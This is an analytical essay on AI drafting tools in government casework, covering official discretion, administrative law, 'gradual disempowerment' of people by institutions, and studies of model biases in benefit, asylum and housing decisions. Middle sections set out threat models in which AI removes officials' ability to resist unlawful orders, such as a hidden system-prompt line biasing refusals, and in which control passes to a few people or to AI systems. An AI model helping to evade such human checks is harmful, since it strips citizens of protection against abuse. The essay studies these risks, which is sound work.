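Goldsmith said in the Harvard interview that discretion "moves", and that part of it goes "into technical system design". His position is closer to that of Bovens and Zouridis than his criticism of them suggests. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much discretion goes to the designers, which Goldsmith and Yang do not measure.

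### How consistent officials are without the tools

Losing some human judgment matters less if that judgment was poor. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in 1969 that officials held far more discretion than they needed. Reiss (1970), in a review of Davis's book *Discretionary Justice*, quotes his proposal to abolish the unnecessary discretion and "to confine, to structure, and to check" the rest. Rules would confine discretion, openness would structure it, and supervision and review would check it. Davis thought the worst injustice occurred where officials had little guidance and their emotions or favouritism could affect the result. He also worried about leniency, because "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate".

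Reiss, a sociologist, objected that Davis had not shown that unchecked discretion caused injustice or that his remedies would reduce it. He added that rules also create discretion, as Lipsky's account of welfare offices later illustrated.

Researchers have since found good evidence of inconsistency. *Refugee Roulette* analysed some 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. Clerks often assigned cases at random, so differences in merit should roughly even out over many cases. Outcomes also varied with the judge's gender and previous career. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, cites a 2011 study showing a similar spread in disability benefits, with approval rates from under 10% to over 90% among the fifteen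 most active judges in one Social Security office.

Newer figures are less conclusive. *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*, from the advocacy group Human Rights First, found that the Los Angeles asylum office approved 18% of Cameroonian applicants in fiscal year 2020, less than half the national average. Applicants in Los Angeles may have had different claims from those elsewhere, and TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* notes that some variation is natural because cases differ.

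Still, human officials' record is bad enough that drafting tools should not be judged against an ideal official. Peixoto (2025), in *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government (Yet)*, proposes comparing AI with the best available human in the role, who may be overwhelmed by cases.

An office that decides consistently can get every case wrong, for example when a system designer misreads the law. The Center for Progressive Reform describes an algorithm in Arkansas that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A caseworker who had met the patient would probably not have reasoned that way, but the software applied its logic to everyone. Consistency also doesn't establish which level of generosity is right. If every Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians, the court would be consistent but might still be wrong. *Refugee Roulette* recommended better training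 and more effective, independent appeals rather than enforced quotas.

A supporter can reply that a shared error is easier to correct. If a court rejects one instruction in the hardship fund's template, the city can fix every later letter at once, whereas correcting the Miami judges would have meant dealing with each one separately. This reply works well for written instructions but less well for a tendency that a model acquired in training, which is much harder to find.

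The argument from inconsistency is also hard to reconcile with the claim that officials remain in charge. Suppose a drafting tool narrowed the range of the Miami judges' approval rates from 5–88% to 40–50%. Many judges would be deciding differently because of the tool. A supporter who said their discretion was still intact would have to show that the judges had better information, perhaps about conditions in Colombia, and had reached similar conclusions for themselves. A trial could give one group of judges the facts that the software retrieved, and another group the same facts plus a drafted decision. If approval rates converged only in the second group, better information would not explain the convergence.

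### Whether automation fits administrative law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued since *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr 2017) that American administrative law can accommodate a great deal of automation. In a 2021 essay, he points out that the law has never required complete transparency. An agency that penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but needn't explain exactly how a thermometer works. An agency could justify an algorithm in much the same way, by describing the algorithm's purpose and general design and testing it on randomly selected cases that officials also decide. Experts could then examine the cases where the results differ.

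Administrative law exists largely to control officials' discretion, and Coglianese sees an automated state as close to fulfilling that purpose because software has no private interests to pursue. But he expects such a state to lack empathy, and suggests that courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision.

The main objection, made in a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is that courts must be able to trace a rational connection from the evidence through the agency's reasoning to its decision, but how generative AI works is often inscrutable. Coglianese would answer that validation can substitute for a full explanation.

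However, a drafting tool is harder to validate than a thermometer. Coglianese was writing about algorithms whose objectives someone has stated in mathematical terms, and he counted that precision as a democratic gain. An undefined term like "exceptional need" lacks that precision. A thermometer can also be checked against the true temperature, but where a tribunal would uphold either decision, there is no correct answer to test the tool against. If officials' approval rates run from 10% to 90%, the agency has to make a policy choice about which officials the tool should resemble.

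Coglianese has since described limits on agencies' use of language models. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he writes that they can do many routine tasks that agencies would otherwise give to junior staff, interns or consultants. He also reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the national ozone limit, recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. The Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. The agency sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can validate the answer by counting how often such answers are right, and officials would still have to compare the consequences of different limits. But he thinks that if a tool has proved better than people, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts overturn agency decisions.

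Under Coglianese's argument, officials' judgment is safest in one-off policy decisions. It is less secure for a caseworker with hundreds of similar files, because an agency can test that work much more easily. His argument also depends on designers and overseers following the statute and answering to the public. It supports accountable automation better than it supports the claim that the official who signs is still deciding.

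At least one court has held the government responsible for a language model's classifications. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants and later tried to distance itself from the chatbot's answers. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a federal court ruled in May 2026 that the classifications were "the Government's own" because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion.

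The ruling supports the claim that officials remain answerable. But by Ascher's account, DOGE adopted ChatGPT's output wholesale, so someone can be answerable for a decision without exercising much judgment over it. The DOGE staff also wrote their own prompt, unlike a caseworker whose vendor wrote the system prompt, though the city would probably still have to answer for that caseworker's letter.

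### Evidence that would defeat the view

An office could test the comparison with junior staff by planting the same faults in caseworkers' memos and a model's drafts, such as a missing medical note or a recommendation that the evidence doesn't support. If the head of the unit catches 60% of the faults in the memos and 55% of those in the drafts, the comparison holds up well. If the head catches 60% in the memos but only 20% in the drafts, it fails. If the head catches only 20% in both, the comparison holds, but the head was never checking junior employees' work properly.

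Discretionary cases have no single right answer, so they need a different test from planted faults. Officials could receive files on which the law permits either outcome, with drafts recommending approval for a randomly chosen half and refusal for the rest. An official who is in charge should approve both halves at about the same rate. If approvals mostly follow the drafts, the view is wrong about that office, even if its officials believe they decide independently. Tests of assisted reviewers, including a trial with default judgments in Los Angeles, are relevant to this question.

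The claim about accountability would fail if tribunals began to accept "the software drafted it" as an excuse, or if officials under questioning could only repeat the draft. Legal duties of review may help prevent this, but they don't give an office more time to do the reviewing. If two reviewers each have six hours a day and share 240 letters, they have three minutes per letter. If the file behind each letter takes forty minutes to read, they cannot check every letter against its file.

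## The view that many small delegations end human control of institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power and without anyone deciding that they should. Most writing about extreme risks from AI imagines a fairly sudden takeover. A city does not give up control of its government by buying a drafting tool for its hardship fund, but the paper is concerned with the combined effect when every office makes the same reasonable purchase, and companies, broadcasters and armies do too.

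### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, with some terrible exceptions, but are not guaranteed to do so. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because hardly anything gets done unless enough people turn up for work. A government that let its population starve would soon run short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

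If AI can do the work, workers have less unintended influence on institutions. Their deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike doesn't worry an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts may fall behind a rival. The hardship unit faces a milder version of the same choice. If the tool saves each caseworker an hour a day, the unit gets the whole benefit. Its caseworkers contributed at most a tiny part of what kept government responsive, and the loss of that part is spread across everyone in the city. Refusing the tool would mean giving up a large benefit to protect almost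 nothing, and other offices are in the same position.

The economy, culture and the state also affect one another. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers can lobby for rules that let it replace more of them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if people's influence declines in all these systems together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive. They call this a substantial risk and think people can still prevent it, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

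### States that don't need their citizens

States have historically needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed rulers to share power. For example, a government that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and they suggest that this investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

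Rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI systems come to do most of the work, because a government could then live on taxes on AI companies' profits.

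Governments would have several reasons to move in this direction. AI could make administration cheaper and give them an advantage over other states. It could also give them more control, because software doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or object on principle. Life in such a state might be pleasant, with less crime and better services. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

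The argument relies heavily on the comparison with rentier states, which people sometimes misapply. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses it to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily from oil revenue on public jobs and subsidies. It also leaves out the more worrying possibility that a rentier state can be generous. The hardship fund could pay three months' rent to everyone who asked, and its tenants would still have no way to make it keep paying.

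Norway is a harder case for the argument. It has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong representative institutions when it found the oil. Being needed also doesn't guarantee influence. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, recall that the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe. Workers gained power in the west, but lords in the east used their existing power to hold wages down. A state's need for its people therefore seems to be one of several sources of their influence, and much depends on the laws and organisations already in place when that need changes.

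### Officials who refuse, delay or leak

The part of the argument most relevant to drafting concerns the people who carry out orders. Officials have to interpret laws to apply them to citizens, and police officers and soldiers can refuse to act. A government also can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its police and soldiers.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), three legal scholars, describe this check in more detail in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. American law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under the next president. Employees also have moral and political commitments, and some leak information. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. An AI system would keep such abuses secret unless its designers had built it to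 disclose them.

Delay is probably more common than open refusal. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that practical obstacles have always limited presidents more than the Constitution has. Career staff can act slowly, misread an instruction or never hear about it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

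Suppose a mayor wants the hardship fund to turn away nearly everyone from a district that voted for an opponent. Forty caseworkers would have to write three hundred refusal letters, each with reasons that might survive a tribunal. Some would refuse, others would work slowly or file memos recording their objections, and sooner or later one would call a reporter. With a drafting tool, a technician can add a line to the system prompt about reading evidence from certain postcodes strictly, and the tool will produce the letters with reasons included. The mayor then needs the cooperation of only the technician and whoever signs the letters.

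Language-model drafting can satisfy one important premise of this view, because the office no longer needs people who object to produce the text. It also fits the claim that each step makes sense locally, since offices adopt these tools to save time. The same applies to legislation, which Kulveit and colleagues expected AI to help write. The reporter who covered the Kingsland ordinances linked the ordinances to this argument.

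Drafting alone does not make the other premises true. If forty caseworkers still read the drafts, they will notice three hundred refusals from one district and can object. The line in the system prompt is also better evidence against the mayor than a spoken hint would have been, provided someone can obtain it. A drafting tool doesn't collect taxes or break up a demonstration, and the city still depends on its residents for revenue and votes. The caseworkers' check disappears only if the city later dismisses them, or if those who stay lose the time or skill to judge a file.

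Officials' resistance isn't always admirable. The Dutch grants officials who gave some women less money used the same freedom, and staff can stall a lawful programme that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that letting a president carry out an agenda has real benefits. The case for preserving officials' ability to resist is strongest when the order is unlawful.

A model could also refuse, if its developer trained it to. But that would move the check from thousands of officials to a few companies, which a government can pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues list attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. A government can also pick a model whose developer can't control how it is used. DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email, and Rozenshtein notes that Meta couldn't have refused, because anyone can run the model.

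### Elections, resistance and slow adoption

Many readers will object that people can still hold agencies accountable. Voters can remove the mayor, the council can stop paying for the software, and a court can overturn the refusals. A federal court held the government responsible for ChatGPT's sorting of humanities grants.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this and give three reasons to doubt it. One institution can corrupt another as easily as correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes. Intervention can also create a new dependence, because a state that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains economic leverage over them. And the institutions expected to intervene have their own incentives to adopt AI.

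These reasons show that checks can fail, but not that elections, courts and budgets will all fail together, and the argument needs something close to that. Legislatures also have options they haven't yet used. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch uses advanced AI systems in the functions most open to abuse. But as Rozenshtein says of legislative remedies generally, a president can veto limits on presidential power.

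Resistance could also come from outside government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites the Luddites, hunger strikes against AI companies, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

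Kulveit and colleagues have partial answers to Jedlička's criticism. A state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had much effect, though it would have to rely mostly on surveillance and policing. Countries that hold back might also lose out to countries that don't. There is little evidence yet for either answer. The criticism seems strong against the idea that current trends naturally end in disempowerment. It is weaker against the claim that disempowerment is a serious risk, since most of the movements Jedlička describes haven't stopped the technologies they opposed, and he concedes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

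Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a more ordinary future. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list some of what slows AI's economic effects. Companies have to build products around a new capability, organisations have to change how they work, and there are regulations to deal with. AI seems to be changing government slowly too. O'Keefe and colleagues, who are much more worried, agree that it has yet to transform the American executive branch.

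Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who were describing gradual change from the start. As a forum reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, a transformation can be slow and still be different in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need "to envision a world further ahead than we have attempted to", in a passage quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship. That leaves open whether AI could eventually replace people in nearly every role, the premise on which the long-run argument depends. Slow adoption does give people who are watching for a loss of influence time to notice and reverse it.

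### Whether bureaucracy was ever under human control

Large offices were impersonal long before AI, as they were for the Dutch driver who wanted to argue about a missing road sign in the 1990s. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce complicated lives to simple categories and are often indifferent to what happens to individuals.

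Kulveit and colleagues claim that even the coldest bureaucracy needed people to run it, and that this limited how badly it could treat them before it collapsed. But that limit can be very loose. Farrell and Shalizi recount how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took the crops and more than 30 million people starved. That state depended on human labour and officials throughout. Its history is a reason not to rely on human participation as a safeguard, although it hardly shows that removing people would be safe.

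### Control by nobody or control by a few

Other writers agree that officials may lose influence but think particular people will gain it. Rozenshtein describes how a president's staff could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then run every memo through it to check whether the recommendation fits the president's views. Presidents have had time for perhaps twenty or thirty major issues, but with such a model a president could in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit. Staff could keep the model accurate by occasionally checking a sample of its answers with the president. Rozenshtein thinks existing technology is good enough for this. He asks whether the friction that presidents resent, including expert dissent and professional independence, is part of what prevents tyranny.

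O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI favours whoever already holds central power. Much of a country's wealth today lies in the skills of millions of people, which no one can easily control, but a government or company can control data centres and models.

Control could also pass to companies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that states become less able to govern AI as firms become embedded in departments such as health, tax and defence. It cites the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analysis company, who said in 2021 that the firm aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". This shows that a supplier can want a larger role in government, but not that Palantir decides anyone's case.

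Farrell and Shalizi doubt that senior officials will simply prevail over their subordinates, though they don't predict which group will. Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth figures, and the officials responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders turn to reports written by language models, officials can try to manipulate the documents that the models use. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that much of the work in a bureaucracy consists of people at every level adjusting to one another and trading off goals that have no common measure. A tool that followed instructions more closely wouldn't settle those trade-offs, however capable it was.

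An agency could look for signs of who holds power when someone at the top changes policy. Suppose a new mayor orders the hardship fund to favour families with children, half of whom currently get help. If power has concentrated in the mayor's office, a new line in the system prompt might raise that share to 70% within a week across all caseworkers' files, whether or not they agree. If the supplier has the power, the share might jump after a software update that the city never requested, and only the supplier could reverse it. If people have lost control altogether, the mayor's order would change little or change the wrong things, and neither the city nor the supplier could correct it. The mayor might not find out, because the same system drafted the order and reports on the results.

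A mayor's failed order doesn't prove that humans have lost control of the institution, because caseworkers have always ignored some mayors. An auditor would have to check whether the caseworkers were rewriting the drafts. If so, their old check on the mayor would still be working. A successful order is ambiguous too, since the caseworkers may have agreed with it. A lawful order that most of them disliked would be a more informative test.

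Control could also concentrate in a few people who later lose it. A mayor who no longer needs forty caseworkers has gained power over them, but may come to depend on a system that the mayor doesn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that AI could concentrate power, but they ask people to consider that much of it could also pass to AI systems.

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Making a drafting tool follow the mayor's instructions exactly would help if the danger were that no human could steer it, but would remove an obstacle if the danger were that the mayor would misuse it.

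### When delegation becomes hard to reverse

A city could draft every letter with a model and still be in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. People might keep that influence, or the means of regaining it, through effective rights to decide, other ways of doing the work, or institutions able to change the arrangement. For example, a hardship fund that uses a model to draft every letter doesn't meet the definition if the council can cancel the contract next month and the caseworkers can go back to writing letters. A legal right to cancel means much less, though, if nobody remembers how to decide a case.

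Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a way that ability might disappear. Sahoo imagines a future where highly capable AI systems help allocate public resources and draw attention to whatever is most visible. Agencies then keep moving money and experts from prevention to the latest crisis. At the hardship fund, the one analyst who studies why refusals are rising might spend every month clearing a backlog instead. Eventually nobody at the agency can challenge the system's advice, and the values people built into the system remain after public opinion has changed.

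In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions and important but less visible problems are guaranteed some attention. These dates follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast for any real agency. The mechanism is still useful because an agency can look for it, for instance by counting how many of its staff work on anything other than urgent cases.

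Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring, among other things, AI's role in making policy, how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can understand it. Complexity may be a poor guide now that a model can put a bad law into plain English. Counting the laws that began as AI drafts would not distinguish a draft that the council argued over line by line from one it passed without reading.

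## Which choices a drafting system makes before an official reads the text

How much a draft can influence an official depends partly on what went into it before the official opened it. Suppose the hardship fund buys a fairly ordinary tool that reads a tenant's file and produces a one-page summary, a recommendation and a letter. The table shows how a draft moves through this tool.

| Step | The choice | Who makes it | Record | What the caseworker can still see |
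|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model and version to use | Purchasing staff pick the product; the vendor may change the version | The contract, and a version number if the vendor logs it | Usually only the product's name |
| System prompt | How to treat a missing document, or what counts as illness | The vendor or the city's technical staff, perhaps with a lawyer | A text file; older versions only if someone keeps them | Usually nothing |
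| Template | Which headings and outcomes a letter can have | Legal or communications staff | The template file | The headings, but not the options that staff left out |
| Retrieval | Which passages and past cases reach the model | Technical staff set up the search; earlier caseworkers filled the archive | A log, if someone switched it on | Sometimes a list of sources, rarely what the search missed |
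| Summary | Which facts in forty pages matter | Nobody in particular; the model generates it under the instructions | The summary and the original file | The summary, and the file if the caseworker opens it |
| Proposed outcome | Whether to pay, and how much | Nobody in particular, unless an instruction fixes it | The raw draft, if the system keeps it after editing | One recommendation, but not what a second run would have produced |
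| Reasons | Which grounds the letter gives | Nobody in particular, within the template | The letter | The reasons, but not whether they explain the recommendation |
| Screen layout | What appears first and what takes an extra click | The vendor's designers | Release notes, seldom anything in the tenant's file | The screen, but no other arrangement of it |

None of these choices requires changing the by-law, and most look too technical to bring to the council. Researchers have tested several of them by varying one choice at a time while keeping the case the same.

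### Model, instructions and template

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave eight models a lawsuit from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, who had asked 61 US federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a car accident. The plaintiff's pain and suffering came to $750,000, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. Half of the versions of the case required a fixed rule, which applied the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half used a looser standard, which applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived.

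The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it in every run, o4-mini in 79% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state every time, even where the rule required otherwise. An agency that chose among these models by price might therefore have ended up with one that followed the law in every run or one that followed it in only half.

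The looser standard lets a court weigh several connections with each state, so Posner and Saran doubt that it had only one right answer. That makes perfect compliance less reassuring. The judges tended to avoid the cap, perhaps because they thought a badly injured woman should receive full compensation. GPT-5 applied the home state's law in all 100 runs under the standard. If the standard left a choice, GPT-5 made it the same way every time, which is the kind of uniformity that concerns Vredenburgh.

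The system prompt can matter more than anything the applicant writes. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on decisions with explicit rules, such as a mortgage application with a credit score of 672 when the minimum was 680. Adding a vivid account of hardship hardly changed the approval rate, with an effect size of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in similar studies of people. In five immigration scenarios, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 percentage points. But seven of the eight models complied with a direct instruction to approve regardless.

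The experiment shows how much one added line can change a model's output. It can't show how much weight a model would give a tenant's illness, because it treated hardship as irrelevant, whereas hardship is the legal test at the hardship fund.

A template can remove a possible answer. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues asked models which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing. The prompt required a fixed reply format that assigned one household to housing and the other to an emergency shelter. GPT-4 at first refused, on the ground that it wasn't qualified. The researchers repeated the prompt until every model gave an answer they could classify. This makes sense in an experiment, but a drafting tool that worked the same way would hide the refusal from the caseworker. A letter template that offers "approve" and "refuse", but not "ask the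 tenant for the missing statement", has a similar effect.

The order of a template's headings may affect what the system recommends. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on hard legal questions from real cases, the order of the parties and their arguments affected the decisions of every model tested. If the hardship template puts the landlord's account before the tenant's, someone should check whether reversing them changes the recommendation.

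### Retrieved cases and summaries

The hardship tool might also retrieve three similar past cases and give them to the model along with the by-law, which could help the office treat like cases alike. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, from Airbnb's refund rules to the US tax authority's relief from penalties.

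One refund request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. When it saw no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three past cases that matched the guest's except for a few facts. The model approved the refund in none of six runs when the record showed that the company had denied all three cases, and in all six when the record showed approvals.

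Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points across 65 close calls like this one. Telling the model to decide only from the written criteria and the facts of the request reduced the effect to 29 points. Warning it instead that past decisions might contain mistakes reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

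Even with the recorded decisions removed, the larger models reacted to the facts of the past cases. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the accompanying past cases were strong than when they were weak, with gaps of 13 to 41 points. At the hardship fund, a tenant with a fairly serious illness might look less deserving next to three tenants who had been in hospital. A caseworker who saw the list of retrieved cases would probably take it as a sign of careful work.

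These requests were not benefit applications, and the researchers wrote the past cases to closely resemble the requests. A real archive would contain fewer near-copies, which should weaken the effect. When a keyword search picked past cases from a store with no near-copies of the request, the recorded decisions still moved DeepSeek's approvals by 25 points. So if one strict caseworker wrote most of the fund's old letters, some models would draft more refusals, even though nobody had made strictness a policy. Once the tool is in use, letters that began as its drafts will also enter the archive.

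A system also selects what to include when it summarises. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. They used a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on local machines, so that confidential notes never went to an outside company. The model summarised each caseworker's note, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary showed work on a goal in the family's service plan. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

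The model's labels matched the human labels on 80% of notes in the shortest cases, which lasted up to 145 days, and on about 73% in cases of more than 232 days. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for the longest. In the 233-to-387-day group, the model labelled as yes 47% of the notes that the researcher had labelled no.

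Some errors came from missing context. According to one note, a hospital, named only by its initials, had put a mother on a "Form 1". A social worker would connect this with her goal of getting mental-health treatment, but the model did not. In the longest cases, new problems also took priority over the plan. For example, a parent who was supposed to spend more time with a child might be under house arrest, so the caseworker's notes would be about something other than that goal.

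Other notes were unclear even to the agency's own staff. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but they fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating, which wasn't part of the job. Agency colleagues thought a manager might say this didn't count towards the goal, but that perhaps it did, since caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family. If a tool's summary reads "progress on mediation: yes", it reflects only the second view. A caseworker who checks the summary against the file will find that mediation took place and have no reason to change it.

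### Which outcome the model proposes

When nobody has told a model what to prioritise, its recommendation depends on tendencies from its training. The homelessness study by Pokharel and colleagues gives some idea of these tendencies. In one task, eight models considered ten pairs of households from published St. Louis data, ten times each. The prompt mentioned need and scarce resources, but did not say whether housing should go to the household at greatest risk or the one most likely to stay housed afterwards.

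When GPT-3.5 was shown only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, it gave the place to the higher-risk household in about 94% of runs. The other seven models favoured the lower-risk household. St. Louis, like other American cities, is supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so most of these models would have reversed the city's priority unless someone had written it into the instructions.

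The researchers also had two small models rank real households from their answers to official questionnaires. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each model compared pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relationship. For Llama 3 8B, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.25. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, they ranged from 0.03 for young people to 0.48 for single adults.

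Part of this instability comes from the method, because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs. But the rankings also barely correlated with the vulnerability scores that St. Louis uses, and Llama's correlation was slightly negative. Critics consider those scores biased and too simple. Neither the scores nor the models were much better than chance at predicting which families and young people had received intensive help.

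A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separates two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, a model puts household A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no ranking can satisfy. The paper measures this with the formula 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub>, where T is the number of such circles and T<sub>max</sub> is the largest number possible. In the second, a model produces a sensible ranking in one run and a different one in the next. Llama had the fewest circles on all four sets of records, including one of emergency-room patients, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Neither measure would detect a bias that was the same every time.

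Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, looked for bias of that kind in immigration decisions. They generated 10,000 pairs of imaginary applicants to the United States, varying nine attributes such as education, occupation and country of origin. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as an immigration officer and choose one applicant from each pair, then compared the models' choices with those of participants in an earlier survey with the same design.

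The models mostly favored the same applicants as the people did, but by much wider margins. If two applicants differ only in that one has a job contract and the other plans to look for work after arriving, the published estimates imply that people would choose the one with the contract about 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 91% and GPT-4 99%. The figures for choosing a doctor over a janitor are 67%, 87% and 93%. Some of this gap is expected because the survey pooled many people who disagreed with one another, while each model is in effect a single respondent.

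The models did not copy every human preference. People would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian about 35% of the time, and GPT-4 about 59% of the time. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compares experts and models on disability benefits, and it also gives little reason to idealise people. The experts granted benefits slightly more often than the models. In both groups, the number of grants was unrelated to how well the same judges thought the applicants could function.

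All of these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The follow-up on homelessness again used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the child-welfare study used one with eight billion. The main obstacle to testing current large models is confidentiality, since researchers can't send a family's file to a company's servers without permission. Researchers have tested such models on related tasks, such as the refund requests, but no published study seems to have tested one on a large set of real benefit files. An agency with a secure contract could do so. Until then, the existing results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, though they may still apply to an office that runs a small model on its own machines for privacy.

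### Reasons and screen layout

A caseworker may not be able to detect a bad recommendation by reading the reasons for it. When Mao and Zhao interviewed the models, GPT-3.5 wrote that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". But in their experiment, all else equal, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man about 58% of the time, and GPT-4 about 63%. No single answer would reveal this preference, because each choice also involved other differences that could justify it.

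The hot-water case shows how easily a model's stated reasons can change to fit its decision. When the case appeared alongside three weak cases without recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the refund and described the hot water as a listed amenity that wasn't working. Alongside three strong ones, it refused the refund and called the problem a minor inconvenience. Both are reasonable readings of the policy, so a reviewer who saw only one would have little reason to object.

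Human reasons can be incomplete in the same way. Posner and Saran note that most of the judges' opinions didn't mention how the cap would limit the plaintiff's compensation, though it may well have influenced them. But a caseworker at the hardship fund who writes a letter has at least some idea of what influenced them, while one who receives the letter already written has to guess what shaped it.

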